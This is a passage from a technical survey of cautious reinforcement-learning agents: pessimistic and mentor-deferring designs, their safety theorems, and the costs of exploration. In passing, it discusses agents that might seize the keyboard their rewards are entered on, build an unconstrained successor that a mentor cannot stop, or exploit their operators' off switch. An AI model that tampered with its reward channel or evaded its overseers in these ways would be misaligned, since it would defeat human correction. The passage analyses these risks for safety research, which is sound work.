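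They prove that, for any β below 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to a shortfall that shrinks to zero, and the agent's chance of asking the mentor goes to zero. Both results hold with probability 1, provided the true environment is among the agent's world-models and the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor.

The proof starts from the fact that a false world-model either comes to make the same predictions as the true one or loses all its posterior probability. In the long run, the worst-case set therefore contains only models that correctly predict the consequences of the agent's actual actions. Suppose the mentor kept a clear advantage. The agent would keep asking for help with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, so for any number $k$ it would repeatedly see $k$ mentor actions in a row. Its models' predictions of where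 those $k$ actions lead would converge. If the advantage came from rewards within those $k$ steps, the agent would copy the actions into its own plan. The advantage would therefore have to lie more than $k$ steps ahead, where discounting limits it to $\gamma^k$. Since $k$ can be as large as we like, no clear advantage can last.

Like asymptotic optimality, this comparison starts from the agent's current position. An agent already in a trap would still meet the standard, so safety needs a separate argument.

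### The precedent theorem

In this argument, an event $E$ is any condition on the history, up to and including the latest action, that a program can check within given limits on time and memory. "The robot has just hit a sprinkler valve" could be an event, and so could "This action will probably start a fire within a week", if some program within the limits can compute that from the history. Nobody has to write the program or even think of the event. Cohen and Hutter require only that the agent's world-models include every environment that a program can simulate within matching limits.

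1. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a twin that is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. If a program can simulate $\mu$ and check for $E$ within the limits, it can also simulate the twin, so the twin is among the agent's world-models. Write $c_E$ for the ratio of their prior probabilities, so that $w(\mu_E)=c_E\,w(\mu)$.
2. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent has observed. Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same factor, and $w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t})=c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$. No amount of data can refute the twin before $E$ happens.
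3. The worst-case set holds more than β of the posterior. A world-model with a posterior probability above $1-\beta$ is therefore always in it.
4. While the twin is in the set, any plan that starts by causing $E$ has a pessimistic value of 0. If some other plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, then $Y=0$ and the mentor acts. In neither case does the agent itself cause $E$.
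5. The protection can fail only if the twin drops out of the set, which requires the posterior of $\mu$ to fall to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below. This could happen through bad luck, if false models happened to predict the data better for a while. But when $\mu$ is true, the expected value of $1/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$ at the next step always equals its present value. A quantity like this is called a martingale, and it behaves like the capital of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Doob's inequality says that a gambler who never goes into debt has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever multiplying their capital by $c$. The posterior of the truth therefore has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever falling to $w(\mu)/c$.
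6. Setting $w(\mu)/c$ equal to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ gives $c=c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$, and so

$$P\big[\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E\big]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long. It also covers many events at once, because the bad luck in step 5 depends on $E$ only through $c_E$. If the posterior of the truth stays high enough to protect against one event, it protects against every event with the same or a larger $c_E$, so the designer doesn't have to divide the failure allowance among them.

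Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of twin to lock an agent into bad behavior. Their agent averages over its world-models, so the twin must have nearly all of the prior probability to have this effect. A pessimistic agent responds to a twin even when the twin has very little probability, as long as β is high enough to include it among the models the agent considers.

Setting β below 1 keeps the agent from freezing altogether. Almost every action is new under some description, such as "the first left turn after exactly 48,213 right turns". But most such descriptions are long, and if the prior favors short programs, their twins have too little probability to enter the set.

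### How much pessimism does this take?

Suppose the prior halves for every extra bit in a world-model's program. An event that adds 20 bits to the program for the true environment then has $c_E=2^{-20}$. If $w(\mu)=0.5$ and the designer accepts a 1% chance of failure over the agent's lifetime, then

$$1-\beta\ \le\ 0.01\times0.5\times2^{-20}\ \approx\ 5\times10^{-9},$$

so β has to be about 0.999999995. And 20 bits is very little, less than three characters of ordinary text. For an event that adds 200 bits, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $3\times10^{-63}$.

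The value of 0.5 for $w(\mu)$ is also generous. With $w(\mu)=2^{-100}$, even the 20-bit event requires a $1-\beta$ of about $8\times10^{-39}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest an apprenticeship in which the mentor takes the first $N$ actions and the resulting posterior becomes the new prior. That could make $w(\mu)$ quite large, but it can't reach 1, because the twins for events that haven't happened yet keep their weight relative to $\mu$.

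In the forum post that introduced Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for its designers to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that it might end up always deferring to the mentor. He doubted that any method that ignores what people value could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other techniques, though he thought the basic idea was underrated. Deferring forever would contradict the theorem that the chance of asking the mentor goes to zero, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes, so an agent could defer for its entire working life and still satisfy it. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that under a universal prior, an agent's confidence that its rewards will never turn bad can grow more slowly than any computable function.

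Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent can still be useful. They say that an agent that is 99% pessimistic can exploit any pattern that its evidence makes more than 99% certain, and that people overlook many such patterns. At β = 0.999999995, this argument applies only to patterns that are almost certain.

Avoiding some dangers may take much less pessimism than the theorem requires. Suppose human operators enter the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in another, it depends only on which keys are pressed. The two models predict the same rewards as long as the operators do the typing. A Bayes-optimal agent may find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard once to learn which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set values that plan no higher than its value under the satisfaction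 model, which is presumably low. β only has to be high enough for the set to include both models. Cohen and Hutter offer the example as motivation, not proof, and say that the worrying half of such an argument deserves more weight than the reassuring half.

### What the mentor can still bring about

An extremely pessimistic agent need not become a copy of its mentor, as a counterexample from Cohen and Hutter shows. The agent earns 1 for choosing heads and 0.5 for choosing tails. Its mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin and so earns 0.75 on average. The agent's value must eventually be at least about 0.75 at every step, including steps on which it is about to play tails. Starting with tails and then strictly alternating is worth slightly less than that (0.7487 at $\gamma=0.99$), since the worse reward comes first. So whatever β is, the agent has to play heads more than half the time in the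 long run.

That is good for performance, but the example also exposes a gap in the safety guarantee. Let $E$ be the event that an outside observer, who thinks the choices come from either a fair coin or one slightly biased toward heads, becomes 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, $E$ would probably never happen. With the agent in charge most of the time, $E$ is certain to happen eventually, at any β. The precedent theorem allows this because it restricts only who takes the final step. For β close enough to 1, the agent's own choices bring the tally close to $E$, and then one of the mentor's tosses most likely completes it.

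This does no harm with coins, but in a warehouse the agent might hand over the controls when the robot is already skidding toward a shelf. A mentor who would never have let the robot skid may not know how to recover. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own design, since each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions. An event such as "a collision is now unavoidable" would give an earlier warning than "a collision has happened", but it takes more computation to check, so it may fall outside the limits.

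The agent at least has no reason to lure the mentor into causing $E$, because as long as the twin is in the worst-case set, every plan has zero pessimistic value once $E$ has happened.

A mentor may also cause $E$ by mistake. If the rewards continue afterward, the twin's prediction was false, so its probability falls to zero and the agent is free to cause $E$ too. Cohen and Hutter also derive a corollary that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided a program can check for such actions within the limits. The corollary rules out fewer actions than it seems to when the mentor is human, because a tired or distracted person has at least a small chance of doing most things.

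In one respect, though, the mentor's job is easier than that of a supervisor who vetoes dangerous plans. The supervisor has to recognize a danger even in an unfamiliar form, while the mentor only has to avoid it, which people often do without understanding it.

### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent gets its caution from the imagined reward of $-L$ instead of a worst-case set. After a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from change and a great deal to lose, which is why they call the design the Golden Handcuffs agent. Most of the time it simply follows the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior like AIXI's, but a mentor takes over in two situations:

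- *For safety.* If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
- *For exploration.* At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks one of its mentors at random and follows it for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. These stretches get rarer and longer. They have to be long because a mentor's strategy may pay off only at the end.

The schedule starts out very dependent on the mentors. At $\gamma=0.99$ it works out as follows, leaving aside the safety deferrals:

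| Step | Chance of starting a stretch | Length of the stretch | Share of steps that mentors take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10% | 115 | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

In exchange, the agent has a proven rate of learning, which Cohen and Hutter's agent lacks. For any small $\varepsilon>0$, Ebtekar and Cohen consider the steps up to $T$ at which some mentor would do better than the agent by at least $\varepsilon$ from the same position. They prove that the expected number of these steps grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so as a share of all steps it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt[3]{T}$. They describe this as sublinear regret against the best mentor, leaving out only mentors that the agent hardly ever picks.

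Unlike bandit regret, this comparison starts the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up, so the theorem would still hold after an early disaster, as would Cohen and Hutter's performance result. The order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ also omits constants that grow with $L$, which may dominate for a long time if the agent is very cautious.

### Which moments count as new?

The safety guarantee depends on a measure of novelty called stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts exactly at that moment. The first time a smoke alarm sounds has a low stopping complexity, because "halt at the first alarm" is a short program. For a moment in an uneventful afternoon, the shortest program may have to count the steps. To halt at step 48,213,907, it needs about 26 bits for the number and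 up to 9 more to mark where the number ends.

A related quantity, the stopping probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of history $h$. A moment with a stopping complexity of 20 bits has a stopping probability of at least $2^{-20}$. Ebtekar and Cohen turn this into caution in a way that resembles the precedent theorem:

1. Take any world-model that fits the data and any program that halts at the present moment. The prior also contains their combination, an environment that behaves like the world-model until the program halts and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever.
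2. Added together, these combinations have a posterior probability of at least $\kappa M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. The constant $\kappa$ depends only on the programming language that defines the prior.
3. No reward exceeds 1, so the value of the agent's best plan is at most $1-(L+1)\,\kappa M_{\text{stop}}(h)$. This is −1 or less whenever $M_{\text{stop}}(h)\ge 2/(\kappa(L+1))$, and then a mentor acts.
4. The same calculation applies to a history that ends with an action the agent is considering. The agent never chooses an action that would bring it to such a moment.

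Now let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can decide, for any history, whether $E$ has just happened. A program that halts at the first occurrence of $E$ is longer only by a constant. So if

$$L\ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. There is no failure probability here, because the argument holds for every history.

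A larger $L$ also gives some protection against a mentor's mistakes. The agent can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if $n\,(\log_2(n+1))^2$ exceeds $L/2^{K(E)+C}$. If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum, mentors have to cause $E$ at least 37 times before the agent can. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only the first occurrence of $E$, although one could treat the second occurrence as a separate event with a slightly longer description.

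Novelty in this sense doesn't depend on harm. The first day without a damaged parcel is as new as the first fire. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also can't reach a simply described achievement that is beyond all the mentors. They suggest more capable or more adventurous mentors, as long as someone can verify that these are safe. Some alarms are plainly false. For example, the number one million has a short description, so the millionth step counts as newer than most of its neighbors even if nothing happens on it.

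This kind of novelty eventually runs out, because the stopping probabilities along any history add up to less than 1. For $L=2^{20}$, fewer than $2^{20}$ moments (about a million) can cross the threshold. Many of them come at the beginning, since small step numbers are easy to describe. Leaving constants aside, the agent has to let the mentors take about its first 6,500 steps, whatever happens during them.

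### The price of a larger $L$

Novel moments in this sense always trigger a safety deferral, but other moments may trigger one too. To limit the total, Ebtekar and Cohen use the fact that negative rewards never actually occur. Every time the agent gives some probability to a negative reward and doesn't get one, the world-models that predicted it lose ground. Added up over the agent's whole life, the probabilities it gives to a negative reward on the very next step come to at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ on average. For the agent's value to fall to −1, its discounted average probability of negative rewards has to be at least $1/L$. So each safety deferral uses up part of a limited budget, and the expected number of them is at most

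$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from predictions that look more than one step ahead. With $L=2^{20}$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w(\mu)=2^{-100}$, the bound is about 7 billion steps, or 230 years at one decision per second and 84 days at a thousand per second. The agent may defer far less often than this upper bound allows, but nobody has shown how much less.

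Protecting against an event that takes one more bit to describe doubles the required $L$, and with it the bound. For $K(E)+C=100$, the bound is about $9\times10^{33}$ steps. At $L=2^{20}$, the guarantee covers only events with $K(E)+C\le20$. The constant $C$ includes the length of the program that combines the world-model and the halting program, and on a realistic machine that program alone could take up all 20 bits. The guarantee doesn't cover a disaster with a long description at any $L$ that leaves the agent some independence.

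A program that decides from raw camera images whether someone is hurt must be able to recognize people, and $K(E)$, the length of the event's description, includes what that requires. In Cohen and Hutter's bound, $c_E$ reflects only what the event adds to the true world-model. If that world-model already keeps track of people, "someone is hurt" may add few bits. But their bound also includes $w(\mu)$, and Ebtekar and Cohen count it as an improvement that their own bound does not depend on how complex the environment is. Which condition is easier to meet therefore depends on how much an apprenticeship has already raised the probability of the true world-model.

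### Assumptions compared

| | Cohen and Hutter's agent | Golden Handcuffs agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | worst case over the top β of the posterior | average over rewards down to $-L$ |
| Actual rewards | above a fixed positive minimum | between 0 and 1 |
| Mentors | one | one or more |
| Performance | matches the mentor in the limit, with no rate | clearly worse than the best mentor on fewer than order $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ of $T$ steps |
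| Deferral | probability goes to zero | safety deferrals finite on average, exploration ever rarer |
| Never first to cause $E$ | with probability at least $1-(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$ | always, if $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$ |
| Events covered | those that a program can check within the time and memory limits | those that a short enough program can decide |

The safety bound for Cohen and Hutter's agent depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. If that assumption fails, $w(\mu)$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Any class of models small enough to compute with is likely to leave out the real world. Ebtekar and Cohen's proofs about performance and the number of deferrals also need this assumption, but their proof that the agent never causes $E$ first does not. That guarantee would hold even if every world-model were wrong, though the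 agent might then go on calling for a mentor indefinitely.

Both guarantees define events in terms of the agent's own history, so neither covers damage that leaves no trace in that history and that no program within the limits could infer from it.

The guarantee may also fail to stop the agent from building something dangerous. The Golden Handcuffs agent's optimizing policy plans as if no mentor would ever interrupt it. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to programming an agent to believe that its off switch does nothing, so it has no reason to guard the switch. That approach can fail if the agent learns what its operators really do when someone presses the switch. They expect their own design to be more robust, because the trigger is inside the agent and a mentor can take over or shut the agent down when something unforeseen goes wrong. But the agent might create a successor without handcuffs,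 which a mentor who overrides the original may be unable to stop. If building the first such successor is a simple enough event, the guarantee rules out the agent doing it before a mentor has. However, an agent that writes software every day with its mentors' approval might build one out of familiar steps, and distinguishing the dangerous program from all the others could then take a long description.

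## What does caution cost in exploration?

An agent with a mentor can leave anything new to the mentor and still observe the results. Without a mentor, it gets no data on an action it avoids, so if its estimate of that action's value is too low, it may never correct it.

### An underestimate that never corrects itself

In the earlier dataset, arm A has an average reward of 0.6 over 1,000 trials and arm B has an average of 1.0 over two. Their lower confidence bounds are 0.56 and 0.13, so the pessimistic rule picks A. Suppose the true averages are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and the agent keeps using this rule to choose one arm per round.

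As the agent plays A, the new results narrow A's interval and raise its lower bound toward 0.6. B gets no new trials, so its lower bound stays at 0.13. A would have to fail almost 3,000 times in a row before the agent tried B. The agent loses 0.2 per round, which comes to 2,000 over 10,000 rounds and 200,000 over a million. The expected loss of the optimistic rule UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Even if UCB1 starts with no data, its expected loss is at most a few hundred over 10,000 rounds, and that limit is only about 50% higher over a million.

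Just 25 more trials of B, at its true average, would have raised its lower bound above A's. If B's true average had been 0.4 instead, those trials would have reduced the agent's total reward by 5.

The gap is so large because optimistic errors correct themselves and pessimistic ones don't. An agent that overrates an arm plays it and sees the disappointing results. An agent that underrates an arm leaves it alone, so its estimate never changes. (A Bayes-optimal agent can also give up on a good arm too early, but only after weighing what another trial might teach it. The lower-bound rule gives information no value at all.)

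In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) prove a general version. Their agent starts with some data on each arm and then follows the lower-bound rule for $T$ rounds. If the least-tried arm has $m_{\min}$ trials in that data, the worst-case regret is at least the smaller of $0.07\,T$ and $0.15\,T/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$. The proof uses a problem in which the least-tried arm is the best one and all the others give constant rewards, so an agent that doesn't pick the best arm in the first round never will. More data at the start would make the regret grow more slowly, but more rounds of play would not.

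### Trying everything

The obvious remedy is an agent that never gives up on anything for good. Asymptotic optimality demands roughly that, and Cohen and colleagues show where it leads. They distinguish two versions. Under strong asymptotic optimality, the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own value must go to zero, with probability 1, in every computable environment $\nu$:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0.$$

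Under weak asymptotic optimality, only the average of this gap over all steps so far must go to zero. In a bandit where one arm pays off two thirds of the time and the other one third, a strongly optimal agent's probability of playing the worse arm must go to zero. A weakly optimal agent can still play it at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever.

The theorem also needs a No Heaven assumption, under which the agent's value in the true environment never gets arbitrarily close to 1, the value of maximal reward forever. Given that, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof shows that such an agent tries everything again and again:

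1. Choose a situation that keeps recurring, such as the warehouse robot standing at the edge of the loading dock, and an action, such as reversing at full speed. Suppose that the robot takes this action there only twice in its life.
2. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the robot takes the action for the third time, and from then on pays a reward of 1 at every step.
3. Since the robot never takes the action a third time, it observes the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
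4. In the invented environment, the robot could get a value of 1 each time it stands at the edge. Its actual value stays below 1 by some margin, so its shortfall never goes to zero, and it is not asymptotically optimal after all.
5. An asymptotically optimal robot therefore reverses at the edge infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.004%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

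Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from single actions to sequences of any length. The invented environment rewards an event that hasn't happened yet, and an agent that has to do well in every computable environment cannot ignore that possibility. The twin environment in Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem instead punishes one, so a pessimistic agent avoids the event.

### What "incapacitated" means

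In the theorem, an event is accessible if some recognizable situation recurs forever in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They concede that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that can no longer reach any fatal outcome has lost a great deal of ability. For example, they note that mental hospitals know a patient can do fatal harm with just a pen.

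The word is an interpretation, and the theorem also covers less harmful cases. If the warehouse's owners put a rail around the loading dock and improve it every year so that the chance of an accident approaches zero, a fatal fall becomes inaccessible, but the robot can still do all its work. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could explore slowly enough to still be intact when the warehouse is gone.

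The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. Either the event happens, or the situations that allow it become so rare that their share of all steps does not stay above any fixed positive level.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The No Heaven assumption fails for a robot that gets a reward of 1 for every parcel it delivers and learns to deliver them all. The robot then has nothing left to gain, so it can stop exploring without violating the standard. But suppose one parcel in a hundred gets lost whatever the robot does. Its value then levels off at 0.99, the assumption holds, and the standard requires the robot to keep risking its destruction for a possible gain of 0.01. Cohen and colleagues point out that trying to escape the theorem by making the maximum reward easy to earn would amount to freezing the agent's policy. They also note that the asymptotically optimal agents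 known so far, including one based on posterior sampling, try everything even when the assumption fails.

The more questionable premise is that an agent should be asymptotically optimal. Such an agent has to succeed in every environment, so one in which reversing off a dock leads to eternal bliss counts as much as any other. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can likewise decide that the test isn't worth it. AIXI, the idealized Bayes-optimal agent, may stop exploring for this reason. It is not asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues think its behavior is reasonable. The theorem is therefore better as an argument against pursuing asymptotic optimality than as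 a prediction about the agents people will build.

Many practical exploration methods are not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An ε-greedy agent, for example, takes a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the one that looks best. If it explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, it can miss anything that appears only at increasingly rare steps. It can still be unsafe, though. If one of two actions is fatal at every step and the agent tosses a coin between them whenever it explores, its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.6%.

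Sublinear regret asks for even more than asymptotic optimality, because it also counts what earlier mistakes have cost.

### Heaven or Hell

Before an agent tries an action, its observations are equally consistent with an environment that rewards the action forever and one that punishes it forever. So in the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one of two actions leads to a trap, the agent can only guess which.

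A safe third option reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. Suppose again that action $a$ gives a reward of 0.6 per step, while $b$ leads irrevocably to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step. An agent that always plays $a$ loses 0.4 per step if $b$ leads to 1, and one that plays $b$ at once loses 0.6 per step if $b$ leads to 0. Let $x$ be the expected share of time an agent spends on $a$ before committing to $b$, if it ever does. Its regret over $T$ steps is then $0.4xT$ if $b$ leads to 1 and $0.6(1-x)T$ if $b$ leads to 0. The worst-case regret is smallest at $x=0.6$, where both are $0.24T$. Neither waiting nor randomizing can improve on that, because playing $a$ provides no information about $b$.

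Every proof of sublinear regret must therefore include an assumption that excludes such a choice. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions in the literature into three groups: all errors are recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help. The first group includes the finite diameter that the optimistic algorithm UCRL2 needs, the resets that posterior sampling needs, and asymptotic optimality, which does not count past errors. Cohen and Hutter's agent belongs to the third group because it has a mentor.

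Prior knowledge mostly appears in work on constrained MDPs, which have a safety requirement separate from the reward. In these problems, the agent may know from the start which actions are unsafe, or it may have a policy known to be safe.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help will, in general, either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both only if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn.

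Real dangers are often less abrupt than this. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. An agent that could learn from near misses might explore with less risk, but their model doesn't include near misses, and they leave the idea to future work.

### How the balance shifts with time

When mistakes can do only limited damage, the right amount of caution depends on how long the agent can use what it learns. Suppose that arm A is worth 0.6 per round, while arm B has a 10% chance of being worth 0.8 and is otherwise worth 0.4, and that 25 trials of B are enough to tell which. Compared with always choosing A, testing B has a 90% chance of losing 5 in total and a 10% chance of gaining 0.2 per round, so it raises the expected total reward only if more than 225 rounds remain.

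Sentenac and colleagues study this trade-off for agents that start with recorded data and then act for $T$ rounds. The table shows how the worst-case regret of the two classic rules grows with $K$ arms and $m$ recorded trials, ignoring constants and logarithms. The numbers are for 20 arms and 2,000 recorded trials, 25 of them on the least-tried arm.

| Rounds | Optimistic rule | Pessimistic rule |
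|---|---|---|
| $T=1$ | $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ = 0.2 | $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ = 0.2 |
| $T=m$ | $\sqrt{Km}$ = 200 | $m/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ = 400 |
| $T$ = 1 million | $\sqrt{KT}$ ≈ 4,500 | $T/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ = 200,000 |

By this measure, pessimism never does better than optimism. It can do better when the two are measured against the logging policy, the one that produced the data. This comparison matters to a company replacing a working system, which usually wants to be sure that the new one is no worse. If the data are concentrated on a few arms and only a few rounds remain, the optimistic rule uses those rounds to try unfamiliar arms and can perform much worse than the logging policy, while the pessimistic rule stays close to it. If the data cover all arms equally, the optimistic rule is at least as good on both measures at every horizon.

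The algorithm that Sentenac and colleagues propose, OTO, explores only when it can afford to. It uses a benchmark $\gamma$, which is the highest lower confidence bound at the start minus a small allowance $\alpha\beta$. Here $\beta$ measures how uncertain the data leave the logging policy's average reward, and the designer chooses $\alpha$. In each round $t$, OTO calculates a budget:

$$B(t)=\underbrace{\sum_i n^U_i\,(\underline\mu_i-\gamma)}_{\text{exploration so far}}+\underbrace{\underline\mu_U-\gamma}_{\text{exploring now}}+\underbrace{(n^L+T-t)\,\alpha\beta}_{\text{cautious rounds, past and future}}$$

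Here $\underline\mu_i$ is the lower confidence bound of arm $i$, and $U$ is the arm with the highest upper bound. The agent has so far made $n^U_i$ optimistic plays of arm $i$ and $n^L$ cautious plays. OTO plays $U$ if the budget is positive, and otherwise plays the arm with the highest lower bound.

This example uses the dataset with 1,000 trials of A and two of B, $\alpha=0.2$, and confidence bounds that each fail with a probability of about $1/T^2$. With 10 rounds to play, the budget is −0.49, so OTO plays A. With 10,000 rounds, the budget is +406, so OTO starts with B. The switch to B happens at 36 rounds. With fewer rounds, OTO never tries B, because cautious rounds don't change the budget.

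With high probability, OTO falls short of the logging policy by at most $(1+\alpha)\beta$ per round, compared with about $\beta$ for the pessimistic rule. Its regret against the best arm has a bound similar to the optimistic rule's, plus a term of

$$\frac{12K\ln(K/\delta)}{\alpha\beta},$$

where $\delta$ is the failure probability of the confidence bounds. The regret therefore grows only logarithmically with $T$, but the constant is large. In the two-arm example the bound is over 11,000 for 10,000 rounds, while an agent that never tried B would lose only 2,000. The bound drops below the cost of never trying B only above about 63,000 rounds.

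In simulations, the budget caused a much smaller loss than that. Sentenac and colleagues set up 20 arms, ten with 200 recorded trials each and a true average of 0.5, and ten with no data. In one version, all the unseen arms had a true average of 0.25, and the pessimistic rule did best. In the other, one unseen arm had a true average of 0.75. The pessimistic rule still did better over 200 rounds, because the optimistic rule hadn't finished exploring, but the optimistic rule was far ahead over 2,000 rounds. OTO began each run by exploring and switched to the safe choice when its budget ran out, but it never had to switch in the 2,000-round case with the 0.75 arm. If the horizon is unknown, an agent can assume a short one and double it whenever it runs out, though this causes some unnecessary switching.

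A test with records of 11 million mobile advertisements gave similar results. The arms were models that predict which advertisement a user will click on. The pessimistic rule earned more clicks than the optimistic one over 3,000 rounds, but fewer over 300,000 rounds if one of the new models was better than the old one. Picking the model with the best score on logged data and keeping it was the worst method in every scenario. The old model had chosen the advertisements in those logs and scored worst on them, although it was the second best of the eight models on an unbiased sample.

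OTO's budget limits the total reward it may lose by exploring. The budget does not protect against an arm that ends the game, and because OTO explores early, it might pull such an arm in the first round.

### Pessimistic critics in deep reinforcement learning

Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms contain a pessimistic estimate even though they can collect all the data they want. They train a neural network, the critic, to estimate the value of actions. In clipped double Q-learning, which dates from 2018, there are two critics, and the learning target uses the lower of their two estimates for the next state $s'$:

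$$r+\gamma\,\min_{i\in\{1,2\}}\hat q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

If both critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lower estimate is 0.56 too low on average. This reduction grows as the critics disagree more, so taking the lower estimate works like using a lower confidence bound and makes the agent less likely to try the actions whose values are most uncertain.

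Pessimism here is for stability rather than safety. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline reinforcement learning theory, explains that overestimates are harmless or even useful for exploration, but can make the critic's parameters explode and leave the network unable to learn. Normalizing the network's internal features or resetting parts of it may achieve the same stability without pessimism.

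Researchers noticed early that caution hinders exploration. Optimistic actor-critic (2019) kept the low estimate for training the critic and used a high one to choose exploratory actions. In 2021, Moskovitz and colleagues introduced "tactical optimism and pessimism", which uses a bandit algorithm to adjust the agent's optimism during training.

Recent work applies the same idea to agents that start from recorded data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first trains several policies for simulated walking robots. The most optimistic policy maximizes the reward that a learned world-model predicts, and the most pessimistic one keeps to situations where the model is least uncertain. The pessimistic policy did best when the robots continued learning on the same task as in the recordings, but the optimistic one did best when the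 experimenters changed gravity, friction, noise and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four other settings.

The proposed algorithm, HiP3, keeps the whole pool of policies. At each step, a bandit algorithm picks the policy with the highest upper confidence bound for the current state, and HiP3 trains that policy further. The level of caution is therefore chosen optimistically. The table compares HiP3 with Cal-QL, a conservative method that also starts from recorded data, and MBPO, which learns online from scratch. Scores are averages over three simulated robots after 100,000 online steps, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

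| Recorded data | Online task | Cal-QL | MBPO (no recordings) | HiP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random behavior | unchanged | 10 | 72 | 75 |
| random behavior | changed | 7 | 59 | 69 |
| medium and expert behavior | unchanged | 105 | 72 | 93 |
| medium and expert behavior | changed | 77 | 59 | 83 |

After conservative training on bad data, Cal-QL learned less in 100,000 steps than an agent trained without that data. Pessimism is probably not the only reason, since MBPO and HiP3 learn a world model and Cal-QL doesn't. But when the data was good and the task stayed the same, Cal-QL beat HiP3, much as imitation beats more elaborate rules when the data comes from an expert.

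HiP3 also needs some trial runs on the new task to choose its candidates, although a version that ranked them using only recorded data scored only slightly lower (78 versus 82 on four changed tasks). HiP3's performance still drops at the start of online learning. In simulation this means a few falls, which could permanently damage a real robot.

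## Can a mentor or a safe fallback replace exploration?

An agent that avoids an action can still learn about it if somebody else takes it. It can also do without that knowledge if a harmless alternative is always available. The two pessimistic agents with mentors use the first idea. Other designs differ in what prompts a request for help, what the helper must do, and, widely, in how strong their guarantees are.

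### Asking where there is most to learn

After proving that agents that explore thoroughly end up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent called Mentee. Mentee follows the Bayes-optimal policy when it acts for itself. It explores only by letting a mentor act, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more.

Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, Mentee keeps one posterior over world-models and another over mentor policies. The information gain from an observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new posterior and the old one, which measures in bits how much the agent's beliefs changed. If the mentor plays an arm whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected gain from the first play is 0.28 bits. After ten plays, half of them successes, the expected gain from one more is 0.06 bits, and after a hundred it is 0.007.

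Let $G_m(t)$ be the gain Mentee expects at step $t$ from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. It then asks with probability

$$p_t=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_m(t-k)\Big\},$$

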